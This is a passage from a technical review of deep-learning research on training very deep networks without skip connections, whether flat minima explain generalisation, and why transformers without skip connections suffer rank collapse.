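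In a convolutional network, if the starting weights of a 3 × 3 filter are spread evenly over its nine positions, each layer blends neighbouring parts of the image, and little spatial detail is left after many layers. Xiao and colleagues therefore set every position except the centre to zero and filled the centres with a random orthogonal matrix, a method they call delta-orthogonal initialization. Balduzzi and colleagues had used the same arrangement.

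Xiao and colleagues used delta-orthogonal initialisation to train plain networks of 1,250 to 10,000 layers without batch normalisation or lowering the learning rate. The number of passes needed through the training data did not depend on depth. The 10,000-layer network reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10.

Extra width does not explain this success. The 10,000-layer network had 128 filters per layer, so its depth-to-width ratio was about 78. The ratio was only 4 for Li and colleagues' 110-layer plain network, whose plotted loss surface is extremely rough. However, the theory that makes this ratio important assumes Gaussian weights and ReLUs, and Xiao and colleagues used neither.

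When Xiao and colleagues spread the orthogonal weights over the whole filter, networks with thousands of layers still classified all their training images correctly, but their test accuracy fell with depth, to about 70% at 2,048 layers. So two starting points on one architecture's loss surface can both lead to a perfect fit of the training images but very different results on new ones.

Even the 82% is low for CIFAR-10, partly because the first layers shrank the images to 8 × 8 positions to save computation. A 50-layer network without this step reached 89.9%. But test accuracy also stopped improving with depth somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers. Xiao and colleagues concluded that skip connections and batch normalisation probably help to define a better class of models, as well as making training easier.

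### Orthogonal weights with batch normalisation

Li and colleagues' plain networks used batch normalisation, which makes gradients explode in deep plain networks with Gaussian weights. Meterez and colleagues avoided the explosion by using orthogonal weights. Their proof for networks without activation functions assumes that no image in a batch is a weighted sum of the others. The gradients exploded when a batch contained repeated images.

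Meterez and colleagues extended the method to tanh and sine by multiplying each unit's input by a gain that shrinks from layer to layer, so that the activation function becomes almost linear. Every layer still makes the gradients grow a little, but these contributions shrink fast enough that their total stays bounded, as the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

Fully connected networks built in this way, with 100 units per layer and up to 1,000 layers, could be trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary SGD. Their training accuracy depended little on depth and was much higher than that of networks without activation functions, so they had not remained linear. Very deep networks with batch normalisation can therefore be trained without skip connections. These results don't show whether the same method would work for convolutional networks with ReLUs, like the ones Li and colleagues plotted.

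### Deep Kernel Shaping

The theory of random networks describes how each layer changes the correlation between two inputs. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (Martens, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) applies this theory to the whole network at once. Let C(c) be the correlation between the network's outputs for two inputs whose correlation is c. In a deep plain network, C is nearly flat, so it is almost impossible to tell from the outputs which inputs were similar. The paper's method, Deep Kernel Shaping, keeps C close to a straight line by requiring C(0) = 0 and a slope of 1.5 at c = 1. Two more conditions keep the size of the signal stable.

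To meet the four conditions, the method replaces the activation function φ(x) with

γ(φ(αx + β) + δ).

The method calculates the constants α, β, γ and δ from the network's architecture and keeps them fixed during training. In a simple chain of 100 layers with a total slope of 1.5, each layer multiplies small squared differences by only 1.004, compared with 1.467 in a plain ReLU network with batch normalisation.

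Martens and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with a 101-layer network that had neither skip connections nor batch normalisation. For a fair comparison, they tuned the learning-rate schedule for each method with an automatic search that used 36 parallel runs. With SGD, the shaped networks trained more slowly than a standard ResNet. They matched its speed only with the stronger optimisers K-FAC and Shampoo. K-FAC, which was used in most of these experiments, is a second-order method, meaning that it rescales the gradient using an estimate of the curvature. On the elongated bowl ½(a² + 25b²), an ideal second-order method divides the slope along b by 25 and the slope along a by 1, and so reaches the minimum in a single step.

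Even with K-FAC, plain ReLU networks with ordinary Gaussian weights trained slowly. In networks with skip connections, K-FAC had little advantage over SGD. This suggests that skip connections remove a difficulty that a curvature-aware optimiser can also overcome, and poor conditioning is the obvious candidate.

The same team also tested the looks-linear method on ImageNet. With SGD, it trained about as fast as Deep Kernel Shaping once they capped the update size to keep training stable, but with K-FAC it diverged at every setting they tried. They suspect that large steps break the symmetry of the mirrored weights too quickly and make the network extremely nonlinear.

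These comparisons are mostly about how fast training accuracy rises. On test images, the shaped plain networks were still a few percentage points less accurate than the standard ResNet, even with K-FAC. They had fitted the training images as fast as the ResNet, so the gap arose mainly because they generalised less well.

### Tailored rectifiers on ImageNet

Deep Kernel Shaping works less well with ReLUs, which leave too few constants free to meet all four conditions. Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning Without Shortcuts*, therefore turned to the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a constant α instead of setting them to zero. With suitable scaling, each layer changes the correlation between two inputs by

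c → c + ((1 − α)² / (π(1 + α²))) (√(1 − c²) − c arccos c).

For α = 0 this is the ReLU formula from the theory of random networks, and for α = 1 the correlation never changes because the network is linear. Zhang, Botev and Martens choose α for each architecture so that two unrelated inputs end up with a correlation of 0.9 or 0.95. Applying the formula once per layer, a target of 0.9 requires α ≈ 0.43 in a chain of 50 layers and 0.57 in a chain of 100. An ordinary ReLU network reaches the same correlation after about 12 layers, so in this respect a 50-layer network with tailored rectifiers starts out like a 12-layer ReLU network.

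A leaky ReLU can also be written as αx + (1 − α) max(x, 0), so every unit contains a small skip connection around its own ReLU. Zhang, Botev and Martens proved that before training, correlations change from layer to layer exactly as in a residual network with suitably weighted branches. But the linear path runs through a weight matrix in every layer, unlike a real skip connection.

The table compares ImageNet validation accuracy for standard ResNets and for plain networks with tailored rectifiers and no normalisation:

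| Layers | Optimiser | ResNet, 90 passes | Plain, 90 passes | ResNet, 180 passes | Plain, 180 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | K-FAC | 76.4% | 74.6% | 76.6% | 76.0% |
| 50 | SGD | 76.3% | 71.0% | 76.6% | 72.3% |
| 101 | K-FAC | 77.8% | 74.2% | 77.6% | 75.9% |
| 101 | SGD | 77.9% | 70.0% | 77.6% | 73.8% |

With K-FAC and longer training, the plain networks came within 0.6 points of the ResNet's validation accuracy at 50 layers and 1.7 points at 101. With SGD, the gaps were still 4.3 and 3.8 points. Longer training narrowed every gap, so slow optimisation explains part of the difference, but validation accuracy alone cannot show how much.

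The ResNets in the table also have batch normalisation, which could account for some of their advantage. Zhang, Botev and Martens therefore added weighted skip connections to the tailored networks, still without normalisation. At 101 layers with K-FAC, the skip connections raised accuracy from 74.2% to 77.8% when training lasted 90 passes, and from 75.9% to 78.4% when it lasted 180. They therefore added 2.5 points even when the plain network had a well-designed activation function, a strong optimiser and plenty of training time.

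Other results by the same authors for 101-layer plain networks separate the optimiser from the architecture. All these networks trained for 90 passes:

| Plain network, 101 layers | SGD | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 41.6% | 71.8% |
| ReLU with batch normalisation | 43.4% | 67.6% |
| Tailored rectifier | 70.0% | 74.2% |

In the first two rows, replacing SGD with K-FAC raises accuracy by 30 and 24 points on the same surface and with the same kind of starting weights. The second row is the closest match to the plain networks that Li and colleagues plotted. K-FAC only rescales the kind of gradients that SGD uses, which could not help much if those gradients carried no information. The result therefore favours ill-conditioning over uninformative gradients as the reason SGD does badly here.

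Ill-conditioning slows SGD down but doesn't stop it. In a longer comparison with 50-layer tailored networks, SGD reached the same validation accuracy as K-FAC but needed slightly more than twice as many passes over the data. SGD fell further behind with larger batches. With batches of 128 images, SGD reached 72.7% and K-FAC 74.5%; with batches of 4,096, they reached 62.0% and 72.0%.

### Later plain networks

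A more recent method comes very close to the performance of residual networks without a special optimiser. In *Peeking Behind the Curtains of Residual Learning*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024) argue that plain networks fail because each ReLU discards part of the input until only noise is left. They reserve some filters in every block for a "coder", a small network trained beforehand on random numbers, rather than images, to reproduce its input. The coder's weights then stay frozen while the remaining filters learn the task.

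Their ordinary 110-layer plain network had a test error of 36.80% on CIFAR-10. Adding the coder reduced it to 6.37%, compared with 6.61% for the residual network. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary plain network diverged, while the version with the coder had an error of 28.85%, compared with 27.22% for the residual network. The improvement on CIFAR-10 might have been smaller against a stronger baseline, because Li and colleagues got a similar plain network down to 16.44% by starting at a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1.

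On ImageNet, the 50-layer and 101-layer networks with coders had errors of 24.2% and 22.8%, against 23.9% and 22.7% for the ResNets. But Zhang, Yan and colleagues trained their networks with a newer recipe and compared them with the original ResNet results, so the real gap is probably larger.

Whether these networks lack skip connections is debatable. The coder carries an approximate copy of the input past the trainable filters, and Zhang, Yan and colleagues themselves describe a skip connection as a special case of the coder. The looks-linear initialization and the leaky ReLU also provide a nearly linear path through the network. Deep networks evidently need some way to carry the signal through many layers at the start of training, of which a skip connection is the most convenient.

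Other plain networks get this path from the way their weights are written. RepVGG, for example, trains with parallel branches, one of which is a skip connection, and then merges them into a single convolution. The branches can be merged because they contain no ReLU, so Wx + x = (W + I)x, where I is the identity matrix. Zhang, Yan and colleagues list CIFAR-10 errors of 4.65% for a RepVGG network and 4.19% for RMNet, which rewrites a residual network as an equivalent plain one with extra parameters. These results show that the loss surfaces of plain networks contain solutions with low error, but not that SGD could have found them without skip connections during training.

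Shallow networks need skip connections much less than deep ones do. *VanillaNet* (2023) describes a shallow plain network that reached 76.36% accuracy on ImageNet with a richer activation function. Adding skip connections of any type hardly improved its accuracy.

### Which methods change the surface

Deep Kernel Shaping changes the activation function through four constants, all of which the weights and biases can absorb. For example, multiplying a unit's input by α has the same effect as multiplying its incoming weights and bias by α. If we ignore the borders of the image, the shaped network can therefore compute the same functions as the original, and its surface is the original surface in stretched and shifted coordinates. Straight lines stay straight under such a change, so a non-convex surface stays non-convex. However, the gradients and curvatures change, and random starting weights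 land in a different part of the surface.

| Method | What changes | Effect on the loss surface |
|---|---|---|
| K-FAC | Optimiser | None |
| Delta-orthogonal start | Starting weights | None |
| Looks-linear start | Starting weights, after doubling the ReLUs | None compared with the control that failed |
| Deep Kernel Shaping | Starting weights and constants in the activation function | Same surface in new coordinates |
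| Tailored rectifiers | Starting weights and activation function | A different surface |
| Frozen coder | Half of the filters in each block are fixed | Training stays within part of the surface |

The last row depends on the assumption that a block with a coder has the same shape as an ordinary plain block with half its filters frozen. This is consistent with Zhang, Yan and colleagues' measurements, in which 34-layer plain networks run at the same speed with and without the coder. If the assumption holds, SGD can solve the task in the slice of the plain network's weight space where those filters are fixed, even though it fails when it can change all the weights.

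Only tailored rectifiers clearly change the loss surface itself. The other methods improve the starting point, the path downhill or the directions in which training moves. Great depth without skip connections therefore does not by itself make a loss surface untrainable.

### What pictures of these networks could decide

The researchers who trained these networks compared accuracy and training speed but did not compare the shapes of the loss surfaces. Zhang, Botev and Martens conjectured that SGD trains plain networks slowly because they have "worse curvature properties" than ResNets.

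The two 198-layer networks with doubled ReLUs that Balduzzi and colleagues trained would make a good test because they have the same loss surface. One could draw filter-normalised slices around each network's final weights and map the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, as Li and colleagues did. If the slice were smooth around the successful network and rough around the other, the same deep surface would contain both kinds of region, and the roughness seen in a slice would depend on where training ended. If both slices were rough, rough surroundings would evidently not prevent good training, and Li and colleagues' explanation would be much weaker.

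The outer part of such a slice could be misleading, because a random direction changes the two weights of a mirrored pair independently and so destroys their cancellation. The surface could then look rough a short distance from the looks-linear start, even if the optimiser never goes there. Plots at several scales would help, as would a slice along the path the optimiser took.

If Li and colleagues' basin hypothesis is right, slices of the loss surface around the starting weights should be smooth for the mirrored weights and chaotic for the ordinary random ones. The 101-layer ReLU networks trained with SGD and K-FAC would complete the test, since they share the same loss surface and the same kind of starting weights. If the gradients near those weights were as uninformative as the hypothesis requires, K-FAC's 71.8% would be hard to explain.

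## Whether rough surfaces explain higher test error

Li and colleagues wrote that "visually flatter minimizers consistently correspond to lower test error", and concluded that the shape of the surface has a dramatic effect on generalisation. The deep plain networks do have both rough surfaces and high test errors. But the usual argument for flat minima concerns only the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test error, and a high test error can also come from a poor fit to the training images.

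### Splitting the test error

Since test error is training error plus the gap, the extra test error of a plain network, compared with the residual network of the same depth, splits exactly into extra training error and a wider gap. In this table, every residual network started at a learning rate of 0.1:

| Depth | Plain network's initial learning rate | Extra test error (points) | Extra training error (points) | Wider gap (points) |
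|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 56 layers | 0.1 | 7.42 | 6.44 | 0.98 |
| 56 layers | 0.01 | 4.94 | 0.65 | 4.29 |
| 110 layers | 0.01 | 10.65 | 8.69 | 1.96 |

At 110 layers, 82% of the extra test error comes from failure to fit the training images. At 56 layers, that share is 87% with a learning rate of 0.1 and 13% with a learning rate of 0.01. The two 56-layer plain runs have the same loss surface, and both apparently ended in rough regions of it, so roughness alone does not determine whether the extra error comes mainly from failure to fit.

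The split between training error and the gap to test error does not predict how far test error would fall with better training. Lowering the learning rate of the 56-layer plain network cut its training error by 5.79 points but its test error by only 2.48, because the gap widened by 3.31. If the 110-layer network fitted its training images better, some of its 8.69 points might turn into a wider gap in the same way.

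The learning rate also contributes to the 4.29 points at 56 layers, since the plain network started at 0.01 and the residual one at 0.1. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) found that networks trained with larger learning rates usually had smaller gaps. Li and colleagues list no residual network that started at 0.01, so we can't tell how much of the wider gap comes from removing the skip connections.

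### Why flat minima might generalise better

The common argument for flat minima assumes that the test loss is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. Near a minimum with curvature h, the loss rises by ½hs² over a distance s. If the minima of the two losses are 0.1 apart, the test loss at the trained weights is 0.02 above its minimum when h is 4, and 0.5 above it when h is 100.

This assumes that the shift is equally large at sharp and flat minima, which need not be true. Suppose we fit a single weight w to n noisy observations of y = wx by minimizing the loss ½(y − wx)². The curvature h is then the mean of x². Larger inputs make the minimum sharper, but they also make the estimate of w more precise, with an expected squared error of σ²/(nh), where σ² is the noise variance. The extra test loss averages ½h × σ²/(nh) = σ²/(2n), which doesn't depend on the curvature.

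Another argument, which goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in the 1990s, is that networks at flat minima are simpler because their weights need less precision. A weight that can vary by 0.1 without harm takes about 6.6 fewer bits to write down than one that can vary by only 0.001, and a network with a short description can memorise fewer chance details of the training set.

Foret and colleagues proved a bound that makes sharpness part of a guarantee. As *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) restates it, a network with k weights w, trained on n examples, satisfies with probability 1 − δ

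test loss ≤ max L(w + ε) + √([k log(1 + (‖w‖²/ρ²)(1 + √(log n / k))²) + 4 log(n/δ) + Õ(1)] / (n − 1)),

where the maximum is over all changes ε of length at most ρ, and Õ(1) stands for small remaining terms. The bound assumes that random changes to the weights do not lower the test loss on average. For the 56-layer residual network, with 856,000 weights and 50,000 training images, the square root exceeds 3 even if ρ is as large as the whole weight vector. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing here, although it does suggest a quantity to measure.

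The experimental case began in 2016, when Keskar and colleagues found that large batches led to sharper minima and higher test error. Foret and colleagues then built sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for the small change in the weights that raises the loss most and computes the gradient at the changed weights. SAM often improves test accuracy.

Han and colleagues (2025) went beyond correlation by intervening on flatness during grokking, in which a network first memorises its training set and generalises only much later. According to *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025), preventing the network from becoming flatter hindered its progress beyond memorisation.

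### The counterexample by rescaling

Moving the two-weight network from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises its largest curvature from 4 to 200 without changing its output. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the same kind of rescaling works in ReLU networks. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α divides the curvatures within the first layer by α² and multiplies those within the second by α². Unless the Hessian is zero, at least one layer has positive curvature at the minimum, so a suitable α can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large without changing the test error.

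Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling several layers can enlarge many eigenvalues at once, which addresses the objection that a minimum can be wide even if a few directions are steep. The number of non-zero eigenvalues that stay small is at most the number of weights in the smallest layer.

Measuring flatness by volume also fails, because it makes every minimum equally flat. In the two-weight network, the loss is below 0.01 wherever w₁w₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = R, this region has an area of 0.2 ln R, which grows without limit as R increases. Dinh and colleagues proved that the low-loss region around every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer also has infinite volume, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero.

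*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) extends the result about sharp minima to a wider class of symmetries. These theorems refute the idea that good generalisation requires low raw sharpness, but they do not show that SGD ever reaches the artificially sharp solutions. In deep linear networks, for example, the same paper proves that training converges to one particular sharpness. Dinh and colleagues also noted that, among the minima training normally finds, those that generalise well tend to be flatter.

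### Measures that correct for scale

Proponents of flatness responded by measuring changes relative to the size of the weights. Kwon and colleagues proposed adaptive sharpness in 2021, and Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested it widely. In one version it is

max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ|,

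so each weight may change by at most a fraction ρ of its own size. If a rescaling makes a weight ten times as large, the allowed change grows tenfold too, and the result stays the same. For random changes and small ρ, the average version at a minimum is

(ρ²/2) Σᵢ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ,

where Hᵢᵢ is the curvature along weight i. This closely resembles the weighted trace that governs filter-normalised slices, except that those weight each curvature by the mean square of the whole filter. Li and colleagues' plots therefore escape the counterexample by rescaling as well.

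Even after correcting for the size of the weights, sharpness can change for reasons unrelated to test error. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, scaling up the weights of its output layer makes it more confident, which eventually lowers both the cross-entropy loss and the adaptive sharpness. The test error stays the same because no classification changes. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measured sharpness after rescaling each image's class scores to a standard spread.

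Dinh and colleagues' broader objection also still applies. If we describe a weight w by another number η, with w = g(η), the curvature at a minimum is multiplied by g′(η)². Where g′ is 5, a curvature of 4 becomes 100. Flatness is therefore defined only once we have chosen coordinates, and measuring each weight relative to its size is one choice among many. We need experiments to find out whether flatness measured this way predicts generalisation.

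### Tests on thousands of networks

Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 convolutional networks without skip connections on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven settings with three possible values each. Including repetitions and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks in total. They stopped each run when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01, so nearly all the networks fitted at least 99% of their training images. Differences in test error between these networks therefore come almost entirely from the gap between training and test error, whereas Li and colleagues' results mix differences in this gap with differences in training error.

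For each network, they searched for the largest worst-case change, relative to the size of the weights, that kept the training error at or below 10%. They used the inverse of this change as the sharpness. They calculated Kendall's rank correlation between sharpness and the gap, which is the share of network pairs ranked in the same order by both quantities minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The correlation over all networks was 0.484, so the sharper network had the larger gap in about 74% of pairs.

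The next table shows the average correlation among networks that differ in only one setting. The last column shows how well the setting itself predicts the gap, assuming the order practitioners expect, such as smaller gaps for deeper networks.

| Setting that differs | Sharpness | The setting itself |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.652 |
| Dropout | 0.148 | 0.969 |
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.733 |
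| Depth | 0.824 | 0.909 |
| Optimiser | 0.297 | −0.055 |
| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| Width | 0.269 | 0.171 |

This is the best large-scale evidence for sharpness, and it includes depth. But depth had the opposite effect from the one Li and colleagues describe. Between about 7 and 25 layers, deeper networks were less sharp and had smaller gaps. The number of layers also predicted the gap better than sharpness did. The correlation of 0.824 between sharpness and the gap could therefore arise if depth affects each separately.

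Jiang and colleagues tested for such common causes by measuring how much information the scaled sharpness gives about the order of the gaps when up to two of the settings are already known. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (complete information), it scored 0.054 in its least favourable case, while a random measure scored 0.0001. The scaled sharpness did better than any other measure they tested, but little of its predictive power is clearly independent of the settings. Even that part may not be causal, because the other five settings could still vary.

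Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected to the averaging. A measure that is always right in nine situations and always wrong in the tenth has an average error of only 10%, but it cannot be a correct general explanation. They compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting, such as depth or learning rate, using ten random seeds for each network, and recorded how often each of 24 measures predicted the wrong order. Across about 1.6 million rankings, every measure was wrong every time in at least one situation.

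Changes in depth were especially hard to predict. One flatness-based measure did well when depth rose from three to four but failed completely from four to five. Most of its failures came from CIFAR-10. On that dataset no measure did much better than chance on average, although Jiang and colleagues had found several good predictors. The two groups used different networks and ranges of settings; for example, most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used dropout, while Dziugaite and colleagues' did not. A relationship that depends on such choices is a poor basis for explaining what happens between 20 and 110 layers.

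Andriushchenko and colleagues compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, because a change in either changes the loss surface. They trained 200 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Adaptive sharpness correlated strongly with test error among networks trained with the same image augmentation, but across all the networks the correlation was 0.30 in one version of the comparison and −0.36 in another.

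They found even less support in transformers, which process their input with attention layers instead of convolutions. Among 56 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Sharpness did not predict which of 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, performed best after further training on ImageNet. For 50 versions of the language model BERT, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. The flattest networks did not reliably generalise well in any of these groups.

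The learning rate partly explains why the correlation between sharpness and test error changes sign. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, larger learning rates led to lower adaptive sharpness. Where a larger rate also improves test accuracy, flatter networks tend to have lower test error. In the CLIP models, larger rates also lowered sharpness, but they damaged useful features from the original training, so the flatter models did worse on unusual images such as sketches.

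### Results from theory and newer measures

No single measure of sharpness can suit every dataset. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed this with a linear predictor whose coefficients are products of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With suitably scaled changes to the weights, average sharpness is the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. A predictor with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) has an average sharpness of 1 and a worst-case sharpness of 1, while one with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has 2 and 0.5. The first is therefore flatter by average sharpness, and the second is flatter by worst-case sharpness. Average sharpness is the better guide to test error if only a few inputs actually matter, and worst-case sharpness is better if all inputs matter equally.

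Even in two-layer ReLU networks, flatness does not always ensure generalisation. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found cases where flatness provably implies generalisation and others where some of the flattest networks fail on new data. In some of those other cases, algorithms that minimise sharpness still found networks that generalise, so something other than flatness must have helped.

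A theorem in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) shows how flatness can help a network generalize. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁, so a small change to W₁ can have the same effect as a small change to x. If the output barely changes when the weights change slightly, it also barely changes when the input does, so the network gives a new image nearly the same output as a similar training image. Miyagawa measures flatness after removing all directions that leave the function unchanged, so rescaling does not affect the result.

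The theorem applies only to networks that fit their training data exactly under squared loss, and only to test inputs close to training inputs. It does not cover the 110-layer plain network, which misclassifies 8.7% of its training images. Miyagawa also proves that if SGD with batch size B and learning rate η is stable near such a solution, this flatness measure is at most 2B/η. With a batch size of 128, the bound is 2,560 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 25,600 at 0.01. The numerical check used a network with ten hidden units and 25 training examples.

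da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, argue that adaptive sharpness fails for transformers because it removes too few symmetries. In an attention layer, two weight matrices matter only through their product, so one can multiply one of them by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the other. Their measure accounts for this, and it correlates strongly with generalisation in transformers for text and images. Some of the negative results of 2023 may therefore reflect a poor measure of sharpness.

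Mason-Williams and colleagues still found contrary evidence using sharpness measures that do not change under rescaling. They trained convolutional networks and transformers with and without weight decay, image augmentation or SAM. The regularised networks generalised better but were often sharper. Among the unregularised networks, flatter ones had smaller gaps between training and test error, but networks trained with both augmentation and SAM showed no such relationship. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

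The unregularised networks may look flatter partly because their predictions are more confident. Regularisation often keeps a network's predictions on its training images from becoming fully confident, and the curvature of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as confidence grows. If so, sharpness would still be a poor way to compare networks trained with different methods.

### How strong the correlation in the plots is

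Li and colleagues compared about a dozen trained networks, judging sharpness by eye, and reported that flatter minima consistently had lower test error. "Consistently" is too strong even for these networks, because the contour at a loss of 0.1 has almost the same width and shape in the residual networks with 20 and 110 layers, yet test error falls from 7.37% to 5.79%.

In a clearer case from the appendix to their paper, they trained the 56-layer residual network with every combination of two optimisers, two batch sizes, and weight decay on or off. The eight test errors range from 5.89% to 14.30%, although all eight networks lie on the same loss surface. The highest exceeds the 13.31% of the 56-layer plain network, whose slice is rough. A smooth surface around one good minimiser therefore does not guarantee that an architecture will do well on new images.

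Filter normalisation also cannot make sharpness comparable across architectures. In the chain of L weights with loss (1 − w₁w₂…w_L)², setting every weight to 1 makes the network copy its input at any depth, so all these chains make identical predictions and generalise equally well. But the average curvature in a filter-normalised slice is 2L, which is 40 for 20 weights and 220 for 110, so the deeper chain looks five and a half times as sharp. Mason-Williams and colleagues likewise warn against comparing sharpness across architectures, whereas Li and colleagues had presented such comparisons as an advantage of their method.

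Architecture can also affect the plotted loss surface and the test error separately. Removing skip connections makes a deep network harder to fit. Poor fit raises the test error directly and can add negative curvature around the minimiser, so rough surfaces and high test error would occur together even if roughness had no effect on generalisation.

The plain networks with 20 and 56 layers offer the best evidence for Li and colleagues' view that rough surfaces lead to higher test error, provided that the 56-layer network started at a learning rate of 0.01. The two networks have almost equal training losses, but the gap between training and test error is 2.5 points wider for the 56-layer network, whose slice of the loss surface is rough. Poor fit to the training data cannot explain this difference. However, the networks also differ in depth and learning rate, and either could widen the gap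 for reasons unrelated to the shape of the surface.

### An experiment to separate cause from correlation

A better test would train the 56-layer network with and without skip connections at both learning rates, with many random seeds, and stop every run at the same training loss. Any remaining difference in test error would then come almost entirely from a difference in the gap between training and test error. If SGD cannot reach that loss in the plain network, the second-order optimiser K-FAC might reach it without changing the loss surface. A numerical measure of roughness, such as the one Chen and colleagues computed from merge trees, could replace judging roughness by eye.

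If skip connections narrow the gap between training and test error by smoothing the loss surface, runs of the same architecture with rougher surfaces should have wider gaps. Plain and residual networks with equally rough surfaces should also have similar gaps. If the residual networks still generalise better, skip connections must also help in some other way.

These comparisons would still be correlations, so the experiment should also change sharpness directly. One could penalise scale-corrected sharpness when training the plain network and reward it when training the residual network, again stopping at equal training loss. Jiang and colleagues warn that such a penalty can make optimisation harder, and that SGD already has a hidden preference for some solutions that cannot be switched off. According to Wen and colleagues' results, a method designed to reduce sharpness may also improve generalisation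 by other means. The experiment would therefore need several ways of changing sharpness. If the gap followed the measured sharpness whichever method was used, sharpness would be a plausible cause. If equally sharp networks had different gaps depending on the method, sharpness would not be enough to explain the gaps.

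## Evidence from transformers

Li and colleagues plotted the loss surfaces of small image classifiers. Today's language models are transformers, and nearly all have skip connections. Many are also deep, and the largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 blocks with two skip connections each. If skip connections work by keeping the loss surface smooth, removing them from a deep transformer should make its surface rough and hard to train on. Training does fail without them, but the best-understood cause is that signals inside the network become too similar instead of moving apart, which would more likely make the surface flat than rough.

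### The transformer block

A transformer represents text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector of numbers. Let X be the matrix whose rows are these vectors. An attention layer computes

Attn(X) = A X W_V W_O, with A = softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d),

where the W's are weight matrices and d is the number of columns of W_Q. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each token therefore receives a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, multiplied by weight matrices. A small fully connected network, the MLP, then processes every token separately. Attention and MLP together form a block, and each has its own skip connection.

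Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard size. The original transformer normalises after adding each branch's output to the skip path (Post-LN). Most later transformers normalise only the input of each branch (Pre-LN), which leaves the skip path untouched. Deeper Pre-LN branches then contribute a smaller share of the signal, as in residual networks with batch normalisation.

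### Why tokens become alike

Attention averages token vectors, which brings them closer together. In *Attention is Not All You Need*, Dong and colleagues (2021) showed that in a network of attention layers without skip connections or MLPs, the token vectors converge to a single vector doubly exponentially with depth. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank 1. Skip connections create a path that bypasses every layer and carries the original token vectors to the end.

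A toy version with two tokens shows how much the details matter. Suppose each token gives itself a weight of ¾ and the other ¼. Attention then preserves the average of the two vectors and halves their difference. Let the two parts start out equally large, and let the other weight matrices be random and preserve lengths. After 36 attention layers, the difference has this size relative to the average:

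| Design | Difference ÷ average |
|---|---|
| No skip connections | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Skip connections, no normalisation or Post-LN | 0.0002 |
| Skip connections, Pre-LN | About 0.2 |
| Skip connections, branches divided by √36 | 0.7 |

In the second row, each layer doubles the squared average but multiplies the squared difference by only 1.25, so a skip connection alone slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. Post-LN doesn't change this because it rescales both parts equally. The toy model keeps the attention weights fixed, but in a real network they become more even as the tokens become more alike, which speeds up the collapse.

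*Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (He, Martens and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in untrained attention-only networks. Tokens collapsed quickly without skip connections, and at large depths with Post-LN. The paper cites earlier work showing that collapse can reduce the gradients of some attention weights to zero.

This resembles the ordered phase in the theory of random networks, in which all inputs end up looking the same. The plain image classifiers that Li and colleagues plotted had the opposite problem, because batch normalisation puts such networks in the chaotic phase. Batch normalisation subtracts what different inputs have in common, whereas layer normalisation treats each token on its own, so it cannot separate tokens that have become alike.

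Collapse also affects convergence. In *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analysed a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation and proved that, from suitable starting weights, gradient descent reduces the loss by at least a fixed fraction per step. That fraction depends on the smallest singular value of the matrix that enters the MLP, which is the smallest factor by which the matrix stretches any direction. If attention averages all tokens equally and there is no skip connection, this value is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. In the case they consider, a skip connection makes the value positive by adding the attention layer's input to its output. The proof applies only near suitable starting weights, and an analysis of one layer cannot show an effect of depth.

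### Training without skip connections

Bobby He, James Martens and their colleagues removed the skip connections from a 36-block transformer and trained it to predict the next token of Wikipedia text. The training loss stalled at about 7.5, equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 1,800 tokens. Layer normalisation did not help, and neither did Deep Kernel Shaping, the method that had made deep plain convolutional networks trainable.

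Their remedy controls the attention matrices at the start of training. They choose a target for how similar the tokens at positions i and j should be after each block l,

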